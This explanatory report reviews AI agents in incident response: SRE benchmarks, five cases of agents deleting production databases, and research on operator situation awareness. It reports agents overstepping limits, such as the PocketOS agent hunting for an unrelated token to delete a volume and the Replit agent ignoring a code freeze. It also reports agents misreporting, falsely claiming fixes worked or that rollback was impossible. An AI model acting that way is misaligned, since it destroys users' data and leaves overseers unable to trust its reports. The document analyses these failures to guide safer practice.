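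Other published scores depend more explicitly on retries. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that separates read-only diagnosis from restricted changes. The system solved 66.3% of the tasks in AIOpsLab, an older benchmark, where a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. An agent with an independent 20% chance of success on every attempt would score 67% by this rule (1 − 0.8⁵). AOI's success rate per attempt is probably higher than 20%, because successes tend to cluster on the easier tasks, but it can't be calculated from the best-of-five score.

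An agent cannot reset a live system after each failed fix. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes agents working on a production database, where the only way to test a fix was to release it and watch real traffic, so each wrong idea used up a full release instead of a test run. The agents also could not see the decisive evidence, including the record of which transactions were blocking each other. An agent's score on a benchmark with good monitoring may not carry over to a system without it.

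### Sixty faults in one run

SREGym gives the agent an incident and waits for an answer, whereas an on-call engineer often has to work out from a stream of alerts how many incidents there are. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents under these conditions. Each run lasts about 90 minutes and contains around 60 faults, with about six active at a time on average and up to 11 at once. The benchmark removes each fault after four to 12 minutes. It calls the agent every two minutes and lets it work for up to 110 seconds.

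The score gives each fault up to three points. The agent earns the first if it links the fault's alerts to an incident (*a*), the second if it names exactly the right service and the faulty item within it (*b*), and the third if it repairs the fault in time (*c*). Each of these is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and later points count only if the agent earned the earlier ones:

score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × the average over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

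Here *d* is 1 if the agent tried something forbidden, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise. One forbidden attempt halves the score for the whole run.

Tian and colleagues tested ten methods on three applications. Keep-agent scored highest, with 41.3 out of 100. It groups alerts by fixed rules, then calls a language model once per visit to diagnose faults and plan repairs. With Kimi K2.5, it linked 77.5% of faults to incidents, located 49.1% and repaired 1.7%. A fixed table of alerts and responses, which used no language model, came second with 33.5.

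No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, and only three faults across all the runs earned all three points. A few methods often located the faults, but the coding agents Claude Code and Codex located only 4% to 14% of them, depending on the model. The scoring partly explains these low results, because a correct diagnosis gets no credit if its wording isn't on the list of accepted names.

The short time limits explain much of the failure to repair. In SREGym, where agents work on one problem at a time, Codex took an average of 376 seconds to fix a fault without noise and Claude Code took 702, counting time-outs as 1,800 seconds. A fault in SRE-Marathon lasts between 240 and 720 seconds, and the agent has to notice it before starting the repair. At their SREGym speeds, agents would miss many of these deadlines even if the faults came one at a time.

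Tian and colleagues also ran shorter tests in which faults stayed active until the end. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, repaired 50% of the faults when there were five, 18.3% when there were ten and 0.6% in the full marathon. The tests also differed in other ways, including which faults they included and how often the benchmark called the agent, so they don't show how much of the drop came from the time limits and how much from the number of faults.

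Even with extra time, agents often acted on the right service but failed to repair it. This was the most common outcome in the ten-fault tests, at 56% of faults. In one marathon run, Claude Code correctly identified a service with a bad software release. It tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark rejected, then rolled the release back two minutes before the fault was due to end. The rollback came too late to count, but a correct first attempt would have been in time.

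Repair also isn't always harder than diagnosis. In the five-fault tests, ReAct repaired half of the faults but correctly located only a fifth, so it must have repaired many that it never located. As in SREGym, agents can fix a fault without understanding it if they have enough time and their failed attempts do no lasting harm.

### What intervention risk measures

SRE-Marathon also measures intervention risk, the share of an agent's actions that were forbidden or affected services outside the incident. No method tried anything forbidden, so all of the measured risk came from actions that affected other services. ReAct had the highest risk, at 21.7% with Kimi K2.5 and 34.9% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

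This measure is useful for judging blast radius, but it doesn't measure irreversible harm. An unnecessary restart counts as much as a bad configuration change, and the wrong remedy for the right service doesn't count at all. An agent that deleted the wrong orders from the shop's database would count as acting within scope, though the benchmark doesn't test that kind of mistake because it has no tool for deleting application data. An agent can also get a low risk score by doing very little, as Claude Code did, with a score of zero and no repairs.

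To see whether customers were better off, Tian and colleagues compared the number of failed and slow requests under each method with the number in a run where nobody intervened. One method had 50% more, while others had up to 23% fewer. These differences are less reliable than they look. ORBIT, an agent that made no changes to the system, still had 7% fewer when it used one of the models, and another method had 24% more after taking only five actions in three runs.

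### Newer models and stricter checks

The models tested in these two benchmarks are no longer the best available. Tian and colleagues chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna partly for their low price, and Clark and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in the first half of 2026. Newer models are better at repairs but still make mistakes that would matter in production.

The best evidence on how well current agents fix faults comes from *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026), which tested ten models on 20 repair tasks in 3,000 runs, with an hour for each run. To pass, a repair must restore the service under continuing traffic and still hold after a restart or a repeat of the original trigger. It must also leave protected data intact and change nothing outside the task's permitted scope. Averaged over their reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, Claude Opus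 5.5 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 44%.

These scores are not comparable with the 78.5% in SREGym, which has easier checks. Progress within Incident-Arena is clear, since Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, passed only 36%. Even newer models have come out since. With only 20 tasks, the scores are imprecise, and GPT-6 Astra's true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 74%.

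Agents found the right changes quickly, making the first one after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs, the agent made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In 340 of the failed runs, the agent broke no safety rule but declared success before the service had recovered. In another 329, it failed a safety check, often because it kept making changes. For example, some agents set the database connection limit correctly and then raised it above the permitted maximum. Runs passed 70% of the time when the agent left a complete fix alone, compared with 53% when it made further changes.

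An operator could prevent some of these failures by restricting the agent to read-only access once the fix is in place, until the service recovers. Paying for more reasoning would help less. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to only 44% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

Operators also shouldn't rely on the agent's own report that a fault is gone. Fu and colleagues built a version of one task in which a hidden program reintroduced the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had solved the problem, each time because a single test had succeeded just before the fault returned. Monitoring the service for several minutes, independently of the agent, would catch these false reports.

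The averages hide large differences between tasks. On one task, GPT-6 Astra passed all 15 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed none. On another, GPT-6 Astra passed none and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle a particular fault. This supports Google's practice of granting autonomy for one well-tested scenario at a time.

Databases may be especially difficult. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a July 2026 benchmark in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. They also cite R2Act, a study in which between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In November, *DiagDBench* (2026) tested several database agents on 454 problems and reported persistent weaknesses. The shop's full disk is a database problem, so a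 test of web services would be a poor guide to how well an agent would handle it.

Diagnosis scores depend heavily on the grading. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a diagnosis-only benchmark that deducts marks when an agent names extra, wrong causes. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, and GPT-5.5 scored about 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 steps to GPT-5.5's 31 but scored only 30%. The penalty for wrong causes suits an operator who plans to act on the report, since each one could lead to a harmful remedy.

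Agents are also getting faster. *Exo* (2026) describes an agent that builds its own diagnostic tools from past incidents. After practising on 21 SREGym incidents, it cut its median diagnosis time on new ones from 81 seconds to 53, with about the same accuracy. An agent this fast would have less trouble meeting the deadlines in SRE-Marathon.

### Time saved at Google

All these benchmarks test an agent working alone. Google has published two figures for mean time to mitigate (the average time taken to restore service) when engineers receive an AI system's findings and remain in charge of the fix.

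The first is a 10% reduction in time from AI-generated hypotheses, each giving the engineer one likely cause and some ways to check it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say this figure comes from A/B testing, in which some incidents get the new tool and others don't, but they give no margin of error. If Google assigned the incidents at random, the comparison can show that the hypotheses saved the time. The result applies to Google's engineers, who have excellent monitoring data and records of many past incidents, and a smaller company might save more or less.

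The second is a reduction in time of roughly 44% from using Investigation Dashboards, which gather the evidence relevant to an incident on one screen and run over a hundred kinds of automated check. This figure covers only "supported incidents", and Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say what they compared these incidents with. If the dashboards support mainly familiar faults, those incidents may have been quicker to solve even without them. If Google compared them with earlier incidents, other improvements since then could explain part of the reduction. Engineers can also launch remedies directly from the dashboard, so some of the time saved may come from applying remedies faster instead of diagnosing faults better.

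The two figures therefore don't show that dashboards are four times as useful as hypotheses. The 10% is smaller but better supported, and it is evidence that an agent can help with diagnosis even when it cannot change anything. Neither figure shows how often the AI was wrong, or what engineers did when it was. Time to mitigate also leaves out any damage the remedy does, such as deleting records.

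## What has gone wrong when agents acted on live systems?

Since July 2025, agents have deleted databases and other infrastructure that real organisations were using, and some of the people affected have published detailed accounts. Five of these cases are documented well enough to reconstruct. Most of the agents were building or changing software rather than responding to an outage, but they had the kind of access a repair agent needs. Their most common mistake was misjudging which system a command would affect.

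### An empty query at Replit

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests, deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was nine days into building. SaaStr, the community for software companies that Lemkin founded, says the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. When Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had panicked because its database queries came back empty. If that is right, it mistook an empty result for a fault and ran destructive commands to fix it.

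An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model will produce an explanation on request whether or not it is correct. This agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered. It told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases and that it had destroyed every version. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, but according to SaaStr the agent had no access to that documentation. In posts from the time, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin said that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. All the accounts agree that the data was recovered, but an operator who trusted the agent might have stopped trying to recover it.

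The agent could reach live records because Replit used a single database for development and for real customers, which Lemkin had not realised. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and repeated it to the agent eleven times in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce the freeze, so those instructions were the only barrier. The agent said the deletion took seconds, but nobody has published a log with times. A separate production database would have prevented the deletion, and Replit began introducing one for every app within days.

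### A drastic remedy at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool that shows customers their cloud spending was then interrupted for 13 hours. The published accounts don't identify the original problem, so outsiders can't tell whether Kiro misdiagnosed it or diagnosed it correctly but chose a needlessly drastic fix. They also omit how quickly the deletion followed the decision and whether any data was lost.

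Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the event as extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Employees told the Financial Times that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

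These accounts mostly fit together, because both describe an agent with more access than its job required. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but neither account explains whether the engineer gave it or had switched the request off. The accounts differ more directly on a second, earlier outage, which employees linked to another Amazon AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", but it had told the newspaper that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements can be true if the incident was internal.

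A narrower role would have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

### Two commands aimed at the wrong system

Alexey Grigorev runs an online course platform called DataTalks.Club. In February 2026, Grigorev asked Claude Code to set up a second website using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists everything it manages, and its destroy command removes whatever is on the list. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, gives an unusually full account of what followed:

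1. The agent advised keeping the new site separate from the course platform. Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and started building everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. While the agent was deleting them, Grigorev copied over the old Terraform folder. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the production system.
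4. The agent announced that Terraform's destroy command would be a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

The command removed the database, the network and the servers about an hour after the work began. It also removed the automatic backups of two and a half years of students' work. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Deletion protection, a setting that makes AWS refuse to delete a database, would have stopped the command. Grigorev has since turned it on but warns that someone can still switch it off from the command line, so the agent's account should not have permission to do that.

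The second case happened in July 2026, on a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structures, to compare two versions of the structure. Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database for this comparison. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's own blog, explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without asking. The agent had given the live database's address as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped the live database.

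Prisma reset all 22 tables about ten minutes after the agent started work. The agent stopped and told the developer what it had done, without being asked. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources. A reviewer could easily have approved the command that caused the reset, mistaking it for a harmless comparison. Read-only access would have prevented the loss, but the agent could not have done its job, which was to change the database's structure. A separate test database would have allowed the work and protected the live data.

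### A deletion nobody asked for

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In April 2026, its coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) hit a credential mismatch while working in staging, a test copy of the system. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It looked for a credential that would let it do so, found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the command to delete the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

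The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its own rules. The rule it quoted bans destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. That rule doesn't mention cloud storage, but Crane says the project also had explicit safety rules.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, and Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes for scripts are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and he mentions no way to limit one to web addresses. If PocketOS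 needed the token for its production site, even a narrower one could probably have deleted the production volume.

Crane and Abdelwahab also give different accounts of the backups. Crane says that Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared with it, and that the newest remaining copy was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and spent the weekend helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies elsewhere. Crane was writing about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. Railway eventually recovered the data, two days after the deletion according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

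Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours before destroying them, but it immediately destroyed those deleted through the programming interface that the agent used. The same delay in the interface would have made the mistake easy to undo, and Railway has now added it.

### Where the five cases failed

| Case | Main mistake | Stage | Beyond the request? | Control that would probably have worked |
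|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Took empty results for a fault | Analysing information | Yes | Separate production database |
| Kiro | Deleted an environment to solve a problem | Choosing an action | Unclear | Narrower role |
| DataTalks.Club | Used a list that included production | Carrying out the action | Partly | Deletion protection |
| PocketOS | Deleted a volume over a credential problem, and assumed it was a test volume | Choosing and carrying out | Yes | Delayed deletion |
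| Personal website | Gave the live database as the disposable one | Carrying out the action | No | Separate test database |

Only the Replit case clearly began with a wrong diagnosis. At DataTalks.Club, the agent correctly explained why Terraform was creating duplicates but still destroyed the production system. In three of the five cases, the agent acted on the wrong target. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) reported the same kind of mistake on a personal computer. Benchmarks that give the agent a single test system hardly test for this. The shop's engineer could not conclude from a high diagnosis score that an agent can reliably distinguish the main database from its replica.

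All five agents had more access than they needed, but this is partly because mistakes usually become public only when they do damage. If an agent tries to delete the wrong database and doesn't have permission, the result is an error message that nobody reports. Excessive access increases the damage a mistake can do, even though it doesn't cause the mistake.

Recovery depended heavily on luck. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane each got their data back through a feature or copy they hadn't known about or couldn't see, so none of them could have relied on it when deciding how much authority to give the agent.

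### A human slip and an automation bug

People also delete the wrong database. On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, meant to empty a directory on a replica but ran the command on the main database server. He noticed after a second or two, but by the time he stopped the command, only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained (GitLab, 2017). He happened to have made a copy about six hours earlier for other work, but GitLab still permanently lost several hours of changes. *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) estimates that the loss affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The site was down for roughly 18 hours (InfoQ, 2017).

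The GitLab incident is very similar to the DataTalks.Club case. In both, an account with enough permission ran a destructive command on the wrong target, and a copy of the data happened to exist. Wrong targets and very fast damage are therefore not specific to agents, and GitLab permanently lost more data than Replit's or Railway's customer did.

Conventional automation can do far more damage than any of the five agents did. In October 2025, an AWS outage took many companies' services, including ChatGPT, offline for 15 hours. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Two copies of a program were updating the network addresses of a database service. The slower copy replaced a newer list of addresses with an old one, and a clean-up step then deleted the old list, leaving the service with no addresses.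 Each program followed fixed instructions, and engineers could correct the code once they had found the flaw.

The GitLab engineer ran the command he had planned, but on the wrong machine, whereas the agents improvised. When the PocketOS agent ran into an obstacle, it chose a deletion that nobody had mentioned and searched for a credential that would allow it. The DataTalks.Club agent switched to a much broader command when deleting resources one at a time stopped working. Amazon is right that a person with Kiro's permissions could have deleted the same environment, but most developer tools don't initiate a deletion like that on their own.

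An operator can't list in advance everything an agent might try, or fix a bad choice by correcting one line of code. Written rules help, but the Replit and PocketOS cases show that agents can break them. Crane and Abdelwahab, who disagree about much else, both conclude that cloud services themselves must limit what a credential can do and make deletions slower or reversible.

Abdelwahab also claims that people who make a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going. In the July 2026 case, however, the agent stopped and reported the damage. The Replit agent's false statement about rollback suggests that an agent's advice can also be unreliable just when the operator most needs it.

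### What case reports cannot show

Nobody has counted how many times agents changed live systems without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate from these cases. The published reports are compatible with five disasters in 5,000 risky changes, which would be alarming, or five in 50 million, which would probably be better than human engineers manage. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but the newspaper's report includes no numbers to support this.

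Reporting is also selective. A deleted company database is more likely to make the news than a slightly wrong configuration change, but large companies have reasons to keep incidents private. The Kiro case became public only because employees spoke to a newspaper two months later. At least three of the five agents ran on Claude models, which may simply reflect how many programmers use them. *Critical Bug Report*, by a user of Google's Antigravity, describes a Gemini-based agent that wiped a database while troubleshooting a login.

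Many of the people who describe these incidents have something to gain. Madden lists several as failures of tools, not agents, before recommending a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database. That explanation suits a company selling a better tool. Abdelwahab was defending Railway and promoting its safer tools, and Crane had already contacted lawyers. Their technical details can still be accurate, but the causes they choose to blame deserve some suspicion.

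Repeated reports can make an incident look better documented than it is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), which covers the July 2026 deletion, links to three reports, but one is the developer's anonymous Reddit post and the other two are write-ups of the incident. Operators could get much better evidence from their own logs by counting how many changes their agents attempt, how many are blocked by permissions, and how many someone later has to undo.

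## Why do people lose track of a system that automation runs?

When Alexey Grigorev let Claude Code run the command that destroyed the DataTalks.Club database, he knew what the command did, but not that its targets now included the production system.

People who only watch automation do the work tend to lose what researchers call situation awareness, an operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. This loss is the usual explanation for the out-of-the-loop problem.

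### Three levels of awareness, and how to test them

Mica Endsley, the engineer whose work shaped this field, divides situation awareness into three levels. Perception means noticing the relevant facts, comprehension means understanding what they add up to, and projection means foreseeing what they will lead to. Suppose the shop's disk is filling because the replica has stalled:

| Level | What an aware engineer knows | Question that would test it |
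|---|---|---|
| Perception | The replica is nine hours behind | How far behind is the replica? |
| Comprehension | The database is keeping its log of changes because the replica has stopped reading it | Why is the disk filling? |
| Projection | A failover now would lose the newest orders | What would a failover do to tonight's orders? |

An engineer can have the first level without the second, by seeing both the full disk and the lagging replica and never connecting them.

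The standard test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers freeze a simulation at random moments so that people can't prepare, and blank the screens so that they can't look up the answers. The researchers then ask questions like those in the table and compare the answers with the true state of the simulation.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, used it with 30 university students. The students earned points for eliminating coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen, and lost points for any that got through. A computer helped, at one of ten levels of automation. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, for a minute each time, and the student had to work by hand. In the other two, the simulation froze three times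 so that the student could answer questions. Because the failures and the questions were in separate trials, the questions couldn't disturb the takeovers.

An operator could do the same in a rehearsed incident by pausing the exercise, closing the dashboards and asking the engineer what a failover would do, but nobody can pause a real outage. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for another way to measure awareness using brain activity, which they recorded with electrodes in 29 people and with near-infrared light in 24. Few on-call engineers would wear this equipment while responding to an outage at night.

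It is easy to ask engineers whether they understand what is going on, but the answers are unreliable. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between people's measured awareness and their own rating of it. The paper also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 15% reported mind-wandering and fatigued driving. Autopilot could have both effects, because a driver with less to do can look around more at some moments and drift off at others. But drivers who can't tell when they are drifting off don't know when to pay more attention.

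### When automation hides the fault

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) considers three reasons why people become less aware of what an automated system is doing. The automation may change the feedback they get, they may monitor the system less carefully, and they may take in information passively instead of working with it.

The simplest reason is missing feedback. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific with a gradually failing engine. The autopilot compensated so well that the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer make up for it. The jet then fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

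An agent that can add storage without asking could do much the same to the shop. If it adds space whenever the disk passes 90%, the low-space alert may never go off. With the disk filling at 20 gigabytes an hour, an allowance of 200 gigabytes would hide the fault for ten hours. Even an attentive engineer might not notice, because the disk would look healthy. The agent would have to report each addition and how fast the disk is filling.

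### Why steady automation gets less attention

Sometimes the information is available and nobody looks at it. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed at Detroit, killing all but one person on board, after the crew took off without the right flap and slat settings on the wings. According to Kaber and Endsley, the crew relied on an automatic warning, which failed, and did not check the settings by hand.

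Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced this kind of inattention in the laboratory. Forty people did four half-hour sessions of a simple computer flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some people and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

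In a study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people using automation with constant reliability became substantially worse after about 20 minutes at catching the malfunctions it missed than people using automation with variable reliability. Because the study compared constant with variable reliability, this result does not show that people become inattentive only when automation is very good. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable.

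People can therefore monitor automation, at least for half an hour, but tend to neglect it when other work needs their attention. An on-call engineer also has to answer colleagues, update customers and look at unrelated alerts. During a serious incident, it may be worth having one person do nothing but watch the agent. This takes up an engineer's time, but making the agent less consistent to keep people alert would be much worse.

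The 20 minutes in the 1993 experiment don't apply directly to Google's AI Alert agents, which usually finish investigating in about two minutes, too quickly for anybody's attention to fade. It is more likely that an engineer reads 50 correct reports over several months and only skims the next one. The experiment didn't test for such a gradual decline in attention, but experience probably doesn't prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found complacency in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

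### The navigation experiment

A person can also watch everything an automated system does and still not understand it. Similarly, a passenger may see every turn on a journey and be unable to drive the route the next day, because only the driver had to choose the turns.

Endsley and Kiris tested this with a car navigation task. People made route decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. The experiment compared five arrangements, which correspond roughly to points on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale:

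| Arrangement | Who decides | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help | 1 |
| Decision support | The person, after seeing a recommendation | 4 |
| Consensual | The system, if the person agrees | 5 |
| Monitored | The system, unless the person objects | 6 |
| Full automation | The system alone | 10 |

The expert system then failed, and people had to decide by themselves. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually all along. They also had lower situation awareness. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the manual group, but understood less of what those facts meant for the journey. This loss was smaller under the arrangements that left people some control.

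This pattern helps separate the three explanations. If people had stopped looking, or if the automation had hidden information from them, they would probably have known fewer of the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing.

The slowdown might not matter much to the shop, which has six hours before its disk is full. The loss of comprehension matters more, since an engineer with plenty of time can still approve the wrong remedy. Better monitoring data would not fix this loss, because an engineer could see every graph and still not have worked out how they are connected.

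### Judging a remedy from a finished diagnosis

Suppose the agent has already written a report when the engineer logs in at five past two. In it, the agent says that a new release is writing too many audit records, includes a graph of the audit table growing, and proposes deleting last year's records. The engineer opens the table, sees that it is growing, and is inclined to agree.

An engineer investigating by hand would have had to measure the growth. The audit table accounts for only four of the 20 gigabytes filling the disk each hour, and looking for the source of the other 16 leads to the log that the database is keeping for the stalled replica. The proposed deletion would destroy a year of records and leave most of the problem in place.

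Both engineers can repeat the agent's conclusion, and the graph supporting it is accurate. Only the second knows enough to doubt the conclusion, which in this case takes a single subtraction. The first engineer understood the whole report, but the agent had left out the fact needed for that subtraction.

Kaber and Endsley call someone in the first engineer's position a passive information processor, who must understand what another controller is doing and accept or reject it. They consider people poorly suited to this role. An approval gate gives the engineer the same role, unless the engineer has also done some of the investigation.

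Seeing the conclusion first makes this worse. According to Endsley, people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, which leads to confirmation bias. The engineer above checked the audit table because the report mentioned it, and found what it described. To counter this, the engineer could look at the main graphs and write down a guess before opening the report. This takes a few minutes, a delay that would be acceptable for the shop but might not be for a hospital's patient records system.

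### More reliable agents and less prepared operators

Endsley's general rule, the automation conundrum, is that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to know the critical facts and be able to take over. Endsley applied the rule to AI in 2023 and listed, as the first objection to AI, that it was "still not that intelligent". Agents have become much better since then, and by Endsley's rule, their operators are therefore less prepared for the failures that remain.

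A more accurate agent can be the better choice even if engineers check it less carefully. In an invented example, an early agent misdiagnoses 200 of 1,000 incidents, and engineers who check it carefully catch 160 of the mistakes, so 40 get through. A later agent misdiagnoses 20 of 1,000, and engineers who have largely stopped checking catch only four, so 16 get through. Fewer mistakes get through, even though the share that engineers catch has fallen from 80% to 20%.

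That trade is good if the mistakes are unnecessary restarts, but worse if the 16 include a deletion that the more careful engineers would have stopped. Operators therefore can't judge it by the number of mistakes alone, and the case for keeping people well informed is strongest for the few actions that nobody can undo.

AI also makes it harder to understand how the automation works. Pilots can learn the fixed rules of an autopilot, at least in principle, but Endsley points out that systems based on machine learning have no such rules to inspect and that their behaviour can change over time. An engineer who has learned that the agent is good at spotting stalled replicas may be wrong about that after the next model update, and may not know there was one.

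### Does situation awareness predict performance?

All of this assumes that people who are more aware perform better, but the evidence for that is weaker than the theory suggests. *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers that used ten different measures of awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, which means awareness scores accounted for only about 7% (0.26 squared) of the differences in performance.

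The correlation between awareness and performance also varied a lot. Bakdash and colleagues estimate that in an individual case it could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.15, where more aware people do slightly worse, to 0.60. They conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the field may need to revise its main theories.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, describes the association between awareness and task performance as moderately positive. This sounds more favourable than the earlier study's correlation of 0.26, but the difference may be mainly in wording, since researchers commonly call a correlation of 0.3 medium. Only some of the later study's 265 results concern performance, because they also cover seven influences on awareness. Of these, the type of task had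 the strongest association with awareness.

Defenders of the concept reasonably reply that awareness makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. An engineer may understand the stalled replica perfectly but lack permission to disconnect it, or may restart the right program by luck without understanding anything. Awareness should also matter most when automation fails, and an average that includes a lot of routine work could hide this. But this reply needs its own evidence, because if every weak correlation is blamed on the wrong kind of task, no result could count as evidence against the theory.

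Jamieson and Skraaning doubt human factors models because the models did little to predict performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people controlling complex industrial processes. Those simulators resemble a production database more closely than moving boxes do.

An operator shouldn't buy a new dashboard only because it raises awareness scores. A more direct test is to give engineers a wrong diagnosis from the agent in a rehearsed incident and count how many notice the mistake before they approve the remedy. Comprehension questions in the same rehearsal can show why some engineers missed it.

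### Showing the agent's reasoning

The most obvious remedy is to show people what the automation is doing and why, which designers call transparency. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* that it has drawbacks. They tested 24 US Army aviators on a computer simulation with four simultaneous tasks. Software estimated each aviator's workload and could take over a task when the load was too high. The screen showed the automation's state and reasons in some sessions but not in others. The researchers also varied whether the aviator could decline a handoff or the software imposed it.

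Vogl and colleagues found that transparency increased aviators' mental workload, though they had expected it to do the opposite. When the display explained the automation, the aviators were worse at managing several tasks at once and monitoring the systems, and they scored lower on comprehension and projection. The explanations evidently took their attention away from the situation.

Aviators who chose the handoff kept a much better understanding of the situation while control was being transferred than those who were forced into it, and this was the largest reported effect on awareness. They also relied on the automation more appropriately. Overall, a voluntary handoff without explanations worked best, and a forced handoff with explanations worked worst. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the explanations by default and showing them on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

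This study was small, and its result is a better argument for short reports than for leaving out the agent's evidence. The aviators were busy with continuous tasks, and the explanations were about why the automation had stepped in. An engineer who has to approve a failover isn't steering anything and has to judge the agent's evidence, so the agent should still show it. But a narrative of everything the agent tried would give the engineer more to read without making the missing 16 gigabytes any easier to see.

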